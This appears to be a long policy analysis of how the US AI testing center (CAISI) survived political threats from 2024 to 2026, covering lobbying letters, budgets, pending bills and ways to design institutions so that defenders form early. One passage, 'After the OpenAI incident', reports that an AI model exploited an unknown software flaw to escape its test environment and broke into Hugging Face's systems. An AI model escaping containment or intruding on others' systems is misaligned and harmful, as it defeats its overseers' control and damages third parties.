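The EU AI Office is less vulnerable to a change of government because its powers rest on the AI Act. The act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission, which the office is part of, could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. To change the law, the Commission has to propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, normally have to approve it.

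Those powers have little effect if the Commission is slow to use them, and legislators can postpone duties without repealing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, after companies complained that the technical standards were not ready. The same proposal would have given the AI Office more responsibility for systems built on general-purpose models, so an office can gain authority even while the law around it is weakened.

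The office also makes the network less dependent on the United States. The European Commission reported that the office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the third exercise. But it can't provide the US center's access to American weapons experts.

### What allies did in 2025 and 2026

No allied government appears to have protested publicly when the United States removed "safety" from its center's name and mission in June 2025. Britain had made a similar change to its own institute four months earlier, so it was badly placed to object. Diplomats may have complained in private, but in public the partners carried on with the joint work.

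They did the same when officials halted the center's public reports in June 2026. Canada's institute publicly argued that testing should be as transparent as possible, except for details that could help an attacker. This was general advice to evaluators, and the network's account of it does not mention the American halt.

UK AISI published its own comparison of how well open and closed models hack. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese models the US center had also assessed, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An American company without the center's reports could read the British one instead. This helps the public, but it makes the American reports less valuable to the companies that might have fought for them.

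That September the Americans put pressure on the British institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first.

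The administration reversed the request 17 days after that report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The reasons are not public. Britain may have lobbied successfully, or the developers may have wanted British testing back. Two days later Britain and Canada announced that their institutes would share more information on AI risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Closer ties with Canada could help the two institutes share the work, but they would not give Britain another way to get unreleased American models.

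### Indian flight inspectors and American aid

Agencies have sometimes gained money because other countries relied on them. Since 1992 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, has assessed whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards. If an authority fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India because its regulator had too few trained inspectors, so Air India and Jet Airways could keep their American routes but not expand them.

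India's cabinet approved 75 more full-time inspectors days before the FAA announced the downgrade, when it knew one was likely. The FAA restored the country's top rating in April 2015. The Indian regulator gained staff because its weakness threatened airlines' income and the country's reputation, and hiring inspectors was an obvious remedy. The AI network has no comparable penalty, so a member can lose its testers without its companies losing foreign sales.

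Far more people abroad depended on USAID than depend on any AI testing body. It worked in about 130 countries, and a 1998 statute recognised it as an agency. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and had cancelled 83% of USAID's programs by March. On July 1 the State Department took over what remained. The patients and governments that relied on USAID's clinics and food had no votes in Congress and could not threaten American companies' sales.

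Some American aid programs had better protection because they had supporters at home, but these groups defended only the programs they valued, and USAID still closed. Republicans from farm states proposed moving Food for Peace, which buys American crops for hungry people abroad, to the Department of Agriculture. When Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid that July, senators first removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the HIV program, which had long had religious and bipartisan support.

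### Turning foreign support into domestic support

Allies would have the most influence if their decisions affected American companies' costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer releases four major models a year and a second government evaluation costs it $1 million per model. If foreign regulators accepted the US center's results, the developer would save $4 million a year, or $16 million over four years. A campaign that raised the center's chance of survival by five percentage points would be worth $800,000 to that developer, four times the $200,000 cost used in earlier examples.

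The European Union is the most likely place to start, because it could let companies use the US center's results to meet their legal duties under EU law. The EU would need to trust the center's methods and see the evidence, which would also give developers a reason to want fuller reports. But if the EU also accepted results from the NSA or a private auditor, the center would lose much of the protection it gains from the EU relying on it.

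Burnham's proposed G20 compact could create another kind of obligation if it required each government to support independent testing. Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the compact would need the United States and China to take part, and the leaders' summit is not until November 2027. Even if the compact were agreed, a government could satisfy a loosely worded promise with a tester that reported only to ministers.

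Foreign support becomes a liability when it looks like an attempt to restrain American companies. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on its technology firms. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The US center is supposed to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so a European official who praised it for helping enforce the AI Act could give its opponents an argument for closing it.

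Access to models is just as sensitive. Asked why the White House wanted to see new models before Britain did, an official told Politico, "Because they're American companies." Allies would probably help the center less by asking for earlier access to American models than by telling members of Congress how its standards help American exporters or how its tests of Chinese models help both countries.

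## Who defended the US center when it was threatened, 2024 to 2026

Technology companies, universities and nonprofits asked Congress twice in 2024 to write the US center into law. Few of them are known to have objected publicly when officials later replaced its director and stopped its reports. Most of the protests came from members of Congress. The center is still open, but it is hard to show that any outside group kept it from closing.

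### The campaign for a statute in 2024

In the summer of 2024, the coming election put the AI Safety Institute, as the center was first called, at risk, although nobody in government was trying to close it. The Republican platform that July promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and no law established the institute.

Two bills would have supplied one. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the Senate bill. Its other cosponsors included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House bill.

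Two days before that committee took up the Senate bill, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Information Technology Industry Council sent a joint letter supporting it. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists 49 signers, including the two organisers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon signed alongside universities, AI safety groups and the Free Software Foundation. Their case was mostly commercial. They argued that other countries were already writing tests and standards for AI, and that customers would adopt it faster if they trusted it.

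Both committees approved their bills, and on October 21 a larger group wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate, asking them to pass a combined version before the end of the year. SIIA (2024), a software trade group, published a copy with 66 signers, 38 of which had also signed in July. Of the 28 new signers, 26 were companies or trade groups, including Google, Anthropic, Intel and Lockheed Martin. The July signers had stressed voluntary standards, and the larger October group also asked Congress to fund pre-deployment testing.

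No insurer, bank or hospital signed either letter. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, signed only the first, and xAI signed neither. Companies that made AI models or sold software built on them had the clearest stake.

The most prominent sceptic was Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, who was in line to chair it if his party won the Senate. Cruz thought much of AI safety policy would lead to censorship and heavy regulation. In November he asked the attorney general to look into whether foreign organisations, including a British AI policy institute, had tried to influence American policy without registering as foreign agents.

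By then Republicans had won the White House and both chambers, and the sponsors had about two months left. Their best chance was probably to attach the text to the annual defence bill, as FedRAMP's supporters had done in 2022. Congress passed that bill in December without the text, and both AI bills lapsed when the session ended in January 2025. The public record does not show whether Cruz's opposition, a shortage of time or indifference among congressional leaders mattered most.

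The letters may have overstated how much the signers cared. Signing one takes perhaps an hour of a lawyer's time, so a company that signs shows only that it values the institute more than that hour. FedRAMP's vendors, by contrast, had already spent large sums on getting approved when they lobbied for a statute, and they had more than one Congress to get it passed.

### A new name instead of closure, 2025

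Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, and no one from the institute joined the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris. Press reports then said that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 recent hires. This would have hit the institute hard, because it was barely a year old and consisted largely of recent hires. NIST dismissed around 70 people in early March, and officials did not publicly explain why the number had shrunk.

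Developers responded that month when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic asked it to preserve the institute, and OpenAI proposed remaking the institute as the industry's first point of contact with government.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the office but dropped "safety" from its name. The renamed center, CAISI, was to be industry's main contact in government, which was close to what OpenAI had described. The timing suggests developers may have influenced the decision, but officials could have reached the same design without them. Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

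ARI did not oppose the name change. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited the office's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. ARI had helped organise the 2024 letters, so it had an interest in believing they had worked. Carson said the task now was to get the center enough resources and authority.

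Congress did more to protect NIST, the center's parent agency, than to protect the center itself. The administration wanted to cut NIST's budget by $325 million for fiscal 2026, but a House subcommittee proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, as MeriTalk reported. NIST's final budget was $1.85 billion. About $663 million of that was for one-time projects that members of Congress had chosen, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing. Many members had secured money for their own states or districts this way. Without those projects, NIST's budget rose by only about 2%.

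The 2026 budget agreement set a minimum for spending on NIST's AI research but only a maximum for the center. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, it set aside "no less than" $55 million for the research and "up to" $10 million for the center. An administration that spent $4 million on the center would have stayed within that limit.

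### Three months of changes at CAISI, April to July 2026

Accounts of the first dismissal differ. Mitchell reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was still going through the hiring process in April when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, and attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. No leading developer is known to have objected publicly. Anthropic was in the worst position to object, because its support would have drawn attention to the connection that had apparently lost Burns the post.

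Fall resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

Control of the center was shifting too. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to a Reuters account of a report in The Information. That made him an unlikely defender of the center against the White House.

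In May, weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the department removed a website section describing them. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The removal took away one of the few public signs that the center had gained new partners, though it did not show that the agreements had ended.

Cairncross was among the officials who told the center to stop publishing in June. Gizmodo reports that some people inside the administration thought the new executive order on classified testing gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. The center therefore had sympathisers in government, but too few to stop the order.

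### Senator Budd's letter and the reports that still came out

Senator Ted Budd was the first member of Congress known to have challenged the halt in writing. Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios that open results help other researchers and strengthen the whole field of AI evaluation. Much of his argument was also about China, and he cited the center's tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had given American businesses a reason to avoid unsafe products.

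Budd avoided confrontation in the letter. He supported the aims of the executive order, praised the National Security Agency and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". He sent copies to the commerce and treasury secretaries, the NSA's director and the White House chief of staff. A request like this from a Republican is harder for a Republican administration to dismiss as partisan, but it is also easy for officials to decline.

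In July, after the order, NIST still posted a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The assessment found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, as Khanna (2026) noted in a letter to Lutnick. The center's assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, also came out after the order, so the halt seems to have applied less strictly to Chinese models than to American ones.

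Budd may have helped bring this about, but the administration had its own reasons. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it had already told the center to study Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate. The exception was incomplete. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the center's latest reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had specifically mentioned.

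### A unanimous vote, with the money left for later

In the same month as the halt, the House science committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law. The bill would bar the center from regulating anyone, which made the bill easier for both parties to support.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte said that was too little and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill later.

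Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed the $100 million, FedScoop reported. The sponsor, the chairman and Lofgren all favoured an increase, so the committee could probably have agreed on one. They waited, which suggests they expected resistance from outside the committee. They may also have waited because no group was pressing hard for a particular sum.

Outside support for the center's funding had weakened since 2024. In April, 26 organisations asked House appropriators to give NIST and the center more money. Most were nonprofits and universities, but SIIA also signed, as did the software company Workday and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, the trade group that had lobbied for FedRAMP. None of the leading AI developers signed, even counting Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which had signed both 2024 letters along with OpenAI. OpenAI lobbied separately for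 the center in June, and the others may have done so in private.

### After the OpenAI incident

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a test environment and had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack.

In Wilson's account, an event like this lets a politician or campaigner speak for a scattered public. Obernolte tried to do so the next day, when he said at a hearing with Kratsios that the incident underlined the urgency of CAISI's mission.

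On July 31 more than 40 public-interest groups and a number of academics instead called for a congressional investigation and legally binding safeguards. The text of their letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), does not mention the center. The signers argued that voluntary commitments had failed, and the center's testing program, which was also voluntary, was not an obvious remedy. Two of them, ARI and the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, had signed both 2024 letters supporting the institute, so at least some of its earlier supporters were now asking for stronger measures.

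Most of the signers in July 2026 had never supported the center. They included climate campaigners, voting rights groups and an association of voice actors. The incident had broadened public support for AI regulation but brought the center few new defenders.

Members of Congress also divided their attention among several disputes. On August 3 five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it was limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Ten days later Khanna wrote to Lutnick about the center itself, asking him to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the missing web page and the block on reports, and to answer by September 1. By then Burns had been gone for nearly four months.

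### Closer to the White House, autumn 2026

By October 12, the center had its third name. Reuters reported that day that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross.

The day after that news, Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds sent a letter to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the new head of the White House's AI work. They urged the White House to give the center the budget and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted the center, the Energy Department's laboratories and other federal facilities to be able to test models independently, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The published summary contains no objection to the transfer, and a stronger center that answered to the White House would have met most of their requests.

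Other questions were about the government's testing program as a whole. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators wanted to know how much industry had influenced the unpublished rules. If developers had helped write those rules in private, they had less need for a center that published its work.

The clearest objections to the new reporting line came from people outside business. Two former officials, who stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals against current staff, described it to the Associated Press. In the same article, which ABC News carried, a specialist at the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan experts. No leading developer is known to have complained. Some may have preferred the change, since they had learned from the June export controls how much they needed access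 to officials who could halt a release.

By early November, none of these efforts had restored regular publication or led to the appointment of a permanent director. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

### Where the bill and the 2027 budget stand

By late July, H.R. 9363 had not advanced past the committee vote. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine a statute for the center with limits on state AI laws. Combining them could win support from developers who want those limits, but it could also lead supporters of state regulation to oppose a bill they would otherwise accept.

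Young and Cantwell reintroduced their Senate bill in February. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, lists endorsements from SIIA, ARI and three other policy organisations. None is from a company that develops frontier models. SIIA complained that the British institute had ten times the center's staff and funding.

The administration made the largest specific request for the center's 2027 budget. In April it asked Congress for $27 million, nearly three times the existing amount and more than H.R. 9363 would authorize. According to the House Science Committee's briefing, the request would also pay for 34 new AI positions in the part of NIST's budget that includes the center. Of the new money, $5 million was for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them, but two months after the request, officials told the center to stop publishing.

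The same request would have cut NIST as a whole by 53.8%. About two-thirds of that reduction came from one-time projects ending, but the rest of NIST's budget would still have fallen by about 28%. The administration wanted a bigger center inside a much smaller agency, which could leave the center with fewer of the colleagues, laboratories and support services it relies on.

House appropriators approved a spending bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The bill gives NIST's research account $725 million, excluding members' own projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That is $119 million, or 14%, less than in 2026. The Senate committee had not acted by the end of May. In November, five weeks into the new fiscal year,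 ABC News still put the center's funding at $10 million, so the increase had apparently not arrived.

The House bill also shows how a strong constituency, which the AI center lacks, can protect a program. The administration wanted to abolish NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that help small manufacturers improve their production. The appropriators kept its full $175 million while cutting NIST's research. The partnership has a center in every state, and each center has to match its federal money with state funds, client fees or other income. Every member of Congress therefore has factory owners and state officials as constituents who would lose something if the partnership closed.

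### Who acted and who stayed silent

The table sorts the groups by their strongest known action on the center's behalf. "Lobbied" means the group made a direct request to officials or legislators, and "silent" means only that no public action is known.

| Group | 2024: push for a statute | 2025: change of president | Spring and summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Signed letters | Lobbied | Lobbied (OpenAI) | Silent |
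| Technology trade groups | Signed letters | Lobbied | Signed a letter | Silent |
| Other companies that use AI | Some signed letters | Silent | Workday signed a letter | Silent |
| Auditors and evaluation firms | A few signed letters | Silent | A few signed a letter | Silent |
| Insurers | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Purchasing officials | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Security agencies | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
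| Allied governments | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Universities and nonprofits | Signed letters | Issued statements | Signed letters | Spoke to the press |
| Members of Congress | Sponsored bills | Changed the outcome for NIST's budget | Signed letters, approved H.R. 9363 in committee | Signed letters |

Insurers were free to defend the center publicly but had little reason to, and they stayed silent. Purchasing officials, security agencies and allied governments were also silent in public, but they usually argue in private, so some of them may have defended the center that way.

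Only one entry in the table records a changed outcome, and it concerns the center's parent agency. Developers may also have changed an outcome in 2025, if their submissions persuaded Lutnick to rename the institute instead of closing it. Budd may have changed one involving the reports on Chinese models. Neither case is strong enough to enter in the table without evidence from the officials who made the decisions.

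Support also weakened as the threats became more specific. Dozens of companies were willing to endorse a statute that would have committed them to nothing. The later disputes were about a particular director, a halt to publication and a line of authority, and defending the center meant criticising an administration that could bar a company's products from the market. These disputes also threatened the part of the center that developers valued least.

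### Other reasons the center may have survived

Survival alone says little about whether the center had effective defenders. On Lewis's estimates, an agency created by executive action that has lasted 14 months has about an 85% chance of reaching its third birthday. Increasing the yearly risk by 67%, to allow for a president of the other party, lowers this to about 76%. Suppose that strong defenders would have raised it to 95%. Someone who began with even odds that the center had such defenders should then conclude, after seeing it survive, that

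P(strong defenders | survival) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.76) ≈ 56%

The center's survival is weak evidence for or against any of the rival explanations. What happened to the different parts of its work is more informative, because the explanations predict different outcomes for those parts.

The center's **low cost** may have removed one motive for closing it, but not the political ones. Closing it would have saved only $10 million a year, but small budgets did not protect other bodies. In April 2025 the administration put the whole staff of the US Interagency Council on Homelessness on leave, although the council cost only about $4 million a year. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment to save little more than $20 million. Low cost also cannot explain why the administration later asked for nearly three times as much money for the center.

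The center may have survived because it was useful against Chinese models. If so, its work on China should have survived better than the rest, and it largely did. Reports on Chinese models continued after June, while those on American models mostly stopped. Budd and Khanna, from opposite parties, both used China to argue for the center. But the center published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, months after Lutnick had decided to keep the center open, so officials would have had to act on the promise of such work. That is plausible, because DeepSeek had alarmed Washington in January of that year. Still, the loss of the censorship findings shows that even the work on China was not fully protected.

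**Little public attention.** A small technical office can outlast a hostile government if nobody important notices it. This might help explain how the center survived early 2025, when the administration was busy with much larger agencies. It does not fit June 2025, when a cabinet secretary personally announced the center's new name and mission. Attention grew rapidly in 2026 as Anthropic's Mythos and the OpenAI incident made AI security a national issue. The center lost much of its independence during those months, as this explanation would predict, but it also won a unanimous committee vote, and more money was requested for it.

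The administration's own needs explain more of the record than any of these. Officials wanted to test American models for security risks, examine Chinese models and give industry a single contact, and the center could do all three. They had less use for an independent director or public reports on American products, and the center lost both. Early support from developers probably made it easier to keep the center open, since closing it would have annoyed companies that the administration wanted to help. But a center that survives because officials find it useful is still at risk if their needs change.

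## Ways to design an institution so that defenders form early

The law that establishes a testing body can give outside groups a reason to defend it that does not depend on the current administration's needs. That reason is stronger the more a group would lose if the body closed. An audit firm that has spent $3 million qualifying for a federal licence would lose most of the value of that investment. A company with a seat on an advisory panel would lose a few meetings a year, so it could praise the panel in a letter to Congress but would have little reason to do more.

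Support from both parties helps, but it does not by itself lead companies to make investments that depend on the institution. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), argued that AI policy can only be "built to last if it's written by both parties". Lewis's figures on changes of party control partly support this. But the Tax Reform Act of 1986 also had backing from both parties, and Congress later undid part of it because few companies had built anything that depended on it.

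### Seven design choices

The times in this table are rough estimates that draw on older agencies' experience and on the deadlines in the 2026 bills.

| Design choice | Who gains a stake | Time until the stake is substantial | Main cost in independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rule | Vendors and contractors that sell to government | 1–2 years for the first vendors, longer for most | Pressure to approve products quickly |
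| User fees | Developers that need a fast decision | 1–2 years | The payers bargain over priorities |
| Safe harbor | Companies that follow the named standard | 2–4 years | Companies resist changes to the standard |
| Licensed auditors | Audit firms | 1–2 years | Auditors live on developers' money |
| Test sites in laboratories and states | Laboratories, universities and their members of Congress | 6–18 months | Politicians influence where the work goes |
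| Regular public reports | Buyers, insurers and researchers | 2–5 years | Little, though developers may withhold access |
| Duty to answer to Congress | Committee members and their staff | About 1 year | Legislators can press for convenient findings |

Funding test sites creates defenders fastest, because a laboratory has something to lose as soon as it hires people for the work. Spreading the sites across many states wins more votes but weakens each site's stake. If a center spent half of a $20 million budget on outside sites, ten sites would get $1 million each, enough for a small team. Fifty sites would get $200,000 each, enough for about one specialist, and the program would start to resemble Model Cities, which spread its money thinly across many cities.

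Public reports compromise an institution's independence the least but take the longest to create defenders. An insurer will not build a pricing system around reports that might stop next month. A law that set fixed publication dates would reduce that risk and probably help defenders form sooner.

User fees and safe harbors depend on other rules. Fees can buy a developer a faster decision only if it has to wait for one, and a safe harbor is worth little to a company that faces no serious liability.

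Requiring the institution to report to Congress creates only a small stake in its survival, but it can alert the institution's other defenders. If the law required a yearly list of every evaluation the institution had finished, including unpublished ones, defenders could see from the list if it had stopped publishing its reports, and a failure to submit the list would also be news.

### What the 2026 bills would give each group

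Two of the four main proposals would establish a voluntary testing body: H.R. 9363, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), and the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The other two would also make large developers hire auditors. Obernolte and Trahan released the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June and introduced part of it in July as the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

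The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after the OpenAI incident (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed.

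| Proposal | Who would have an investment to lose | Who would gain mainly a talking point | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, as introduced | Almost nobody | Developers it consults, foreign institutes | Center after 5 years |
| Senate bill | Laboratories with testbeds, if the government pays them | Consortium members | Testbeds after 7 years, center never |
| Great American AI Act | Auditors that the center licenses, and laboratories with testbeds | Readers of its summary reports | Center after 3 years |
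| FRONTIER Act | Auditors that a new under secretary licenses | Supporters of the center, which it does not mention | Never |

**Auditors** would gain most from the two compulsory proposals. Under the Great American AI Act, the center would license them, so they would have a direct reason to keep it open. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them instead. That act covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each developer would have to retain a licensed auditor for continuous work, with a report at least every six months.

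The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed auditors from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Auditors would fight to keep this immunity, although it would weaken their incentive to be careful. The under secretary could revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models proved unsafe, which would restore some of that incentive.

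The act sets no deadline for the first licence. The under secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days, but developers get a year to hire a licensed auditor, and that year begins only when the under secretary has licensed one that can take on a client. An official who disliked the law could therefore delay these audits indefinitely by licensing nobody. Developers would still need a simpler yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety policies, starting a year after the law passed. The firms doing that work would need no licence, so their business would depend on the law but not on any particular office.

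The Senate bill could give the national laboratories a stake. It would require the Commerce and Energy departments to set up, within a year, a program of testbeds (facilities for testing AI systems) with the laboratories and other partners. Commerce would normally reimburse the laboratories, but the bill specifies no amount of funding for the center and lets the commerce secretary waive reimbursement. A laboratory that did the work unpaid might want it to end. NIST's director would also have to consult a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups at least quarterly. Members would gain influence and contacts, but most would have little invested.

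**Developers** would gain little from H.R. 9363 beyond a right to comment before the center publishes standards. The FRONTIER Act would give them a more valuable protection by making its own emergency procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order could last no more than 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to show its evidence. Companies that remember the export controls of June 2026 would defend this protection, though an administration might avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction.

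That protection helps a testing body only indirectly. If the commerce secretary has published methods for judging the danger in question, a final order must include an assessment that uses them. Developers would then want competent people to write those methods, but the act does not require anyone to write them.

**Buyers and insurers** would learn most from the FRONTIER Act, which would require each very large developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of every assessment within 30 days. The Great American AI Act requires only periodic reports on aggregate audit findings, which would not help a hospital choose between two models. H.R. 9363 protects information that companies provide unless they consent to its release, and it lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, so the 2026 publishing halt would probably have been legal under it.

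**State attorneys general** could choose to receive the FRONTIER Act's reports and sue developers that broke its rules. This would give officials outside Washington, some of them from the opposing party, a way to enforce the law when the federal government did not. The act would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in the same areas, so the federal law would matter more to these officials than if they still had state laws to enforce.

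H.R. 9363 would require yearly reports to Congress on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on the AI capabilities it expects to matter for national security. The reports would not have to list unpublished evaluations. The bill would also require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, which might have prevented Executive Order 14409 from leaving CAISI out.

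None of the four proposals would make federal purchases depend on a test. The October bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand comes closest, but Vincent says it relies on reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large Pentagon contractors.

The Great American AI Act also shows the limits of adding popular provisions. It would extend a law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that two large technology trade groups praised the extension. But the extension would run to 2035, while the center would expire after three years, so the trade groups would have much less reason to help renew the center than to help pass the bill.

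The draft's fees have a similar weakness. The center could spend them without waiting for Congress to appropriate them, but under the text the director "may" collect them, so a hostile director could decline to, much as Russell Vought told the Federal Reserve that the consumer bureau needed no more money. The FRONTIER Act makes its fees compulsory, but they would cover only the cost of registering developers.

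### An example over four years

An invented law that combines parts of these bills shows how early its defenders might appear. The inauguration date is real, and some of the deadlines come from the bills. Everything else is an assumption:

1. **Assumed politics:** The president signs the law on July 1, 2027. The other party wins the next election and takes office on January 20, 2029, less than 19 months later.
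2. **Assumed auditing rules:** The center issues the first licences after one year. Five developers then have another year to hire an auditor, as in the FRONTIER Act.
3. **Assumed test sites:** Ten laboratories and universities receive contracts after one year, the Senate bill's deadline for its testbeds. They add some equipment of their own.
4. **Assumed purchasing rule:** From January 2029, agencies may buy a product built on a frontier model only if the center has tested that model.
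5. **Assumed reports:** The center publishes on a fixed schedule, and two insurers gradually build pricing systems around the results.
6. **Assumed losses:** If the center closed, auditors would lose 75% of what they had spent, test sites and contractors 50%, developers 20% and insurers all of it. They could reuse the rest.
7. **Assumed pace:** Spending grows evenly between the dates shown, and an investment is worth what it cost.

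| Group | Assumed spending per member by years 1, 2 and 4 | Group's loss, July 2028 (year 1) | January 2029 (inauguration) | July 2029 (year 2) | July 2031 (year 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 auditors | $1m, $3m, $8m | $2.3m | $4.8m | $6.8m | $18m |
| 10 test sites | $0.2m, $1m, $3m | $1.0m | $3.2m | $5.0m | $15m |
| 5 developers | $1m, $5m, $10m | $1.0m | $3.2m | $5.0m | $10m |
| 20 federal contractors | $0, $0.5m, $1.5m | $0 | $2.8m | $5.0m | $15m |
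| 2 insurers | $0, $0.5m, $5m | $0 | $0.6m | $1.0m | $10m |

The campaign in earlier examples cost $200,000 and raised an agency's chance of survival by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile for a group with at least $4 million to lose. After one year, no group in the table has that much at stake. When the new president takes office, the campaign is worthwhile only for the auditors, and only if all three share the cost. Six months later, every group except the insurers has enough at stake. By the fourth year, a single auditor has $6 million to lose and a single insurer $5 million, so the campaign would be worthwhile for either one alone.

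The center therefore gets most of its protection after the moment when it is most at risk. The table leaves out businesses that only read the center's reports, because they have spent nothing that would be wasted if the center closed.

The developers' row leaves out what the law costs them. If each pays an auditor $5 million a year from July 2029, closing the center at that point would waste $1 million of a developer's past spending, but repealing the whole law would save it $5 million a year. Compulsory audits alone would therefore make developers oppose the law. If the law also protected each developer from sudden withdrawals, and that protection were worth $20 million a year (the invented figure from the earlier example), developers would want to keep the law. They might still accept a weaker center, as long as the protection stayed.

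Congress could help defenders form earlier by shortening the timetable. If every group reached its second-year spending nine months sooner, four of the five would have enough at stake by October 2028, just before the election. The law could fund test sites within three months of its signing and give developers three months instead of a year to hire an auditor. But few firms can audit a frontier developer well, and a short deadline might give most of the work to the first firm licensed.

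Signing the law early in a presidential term would help more. If a president signed the same law in July 2029, the next possible change of president would come three and a half years later, when most of the fourth-year investments would be in place.

The result also depends heavily on how effective a campaign is. If spending $200,000 raised the center's chance of survival by only one percentage point, a group would need $20 million at stake to break even. None of the five groups would have that much at stake even by the fourth year, although together they would have $68 million.

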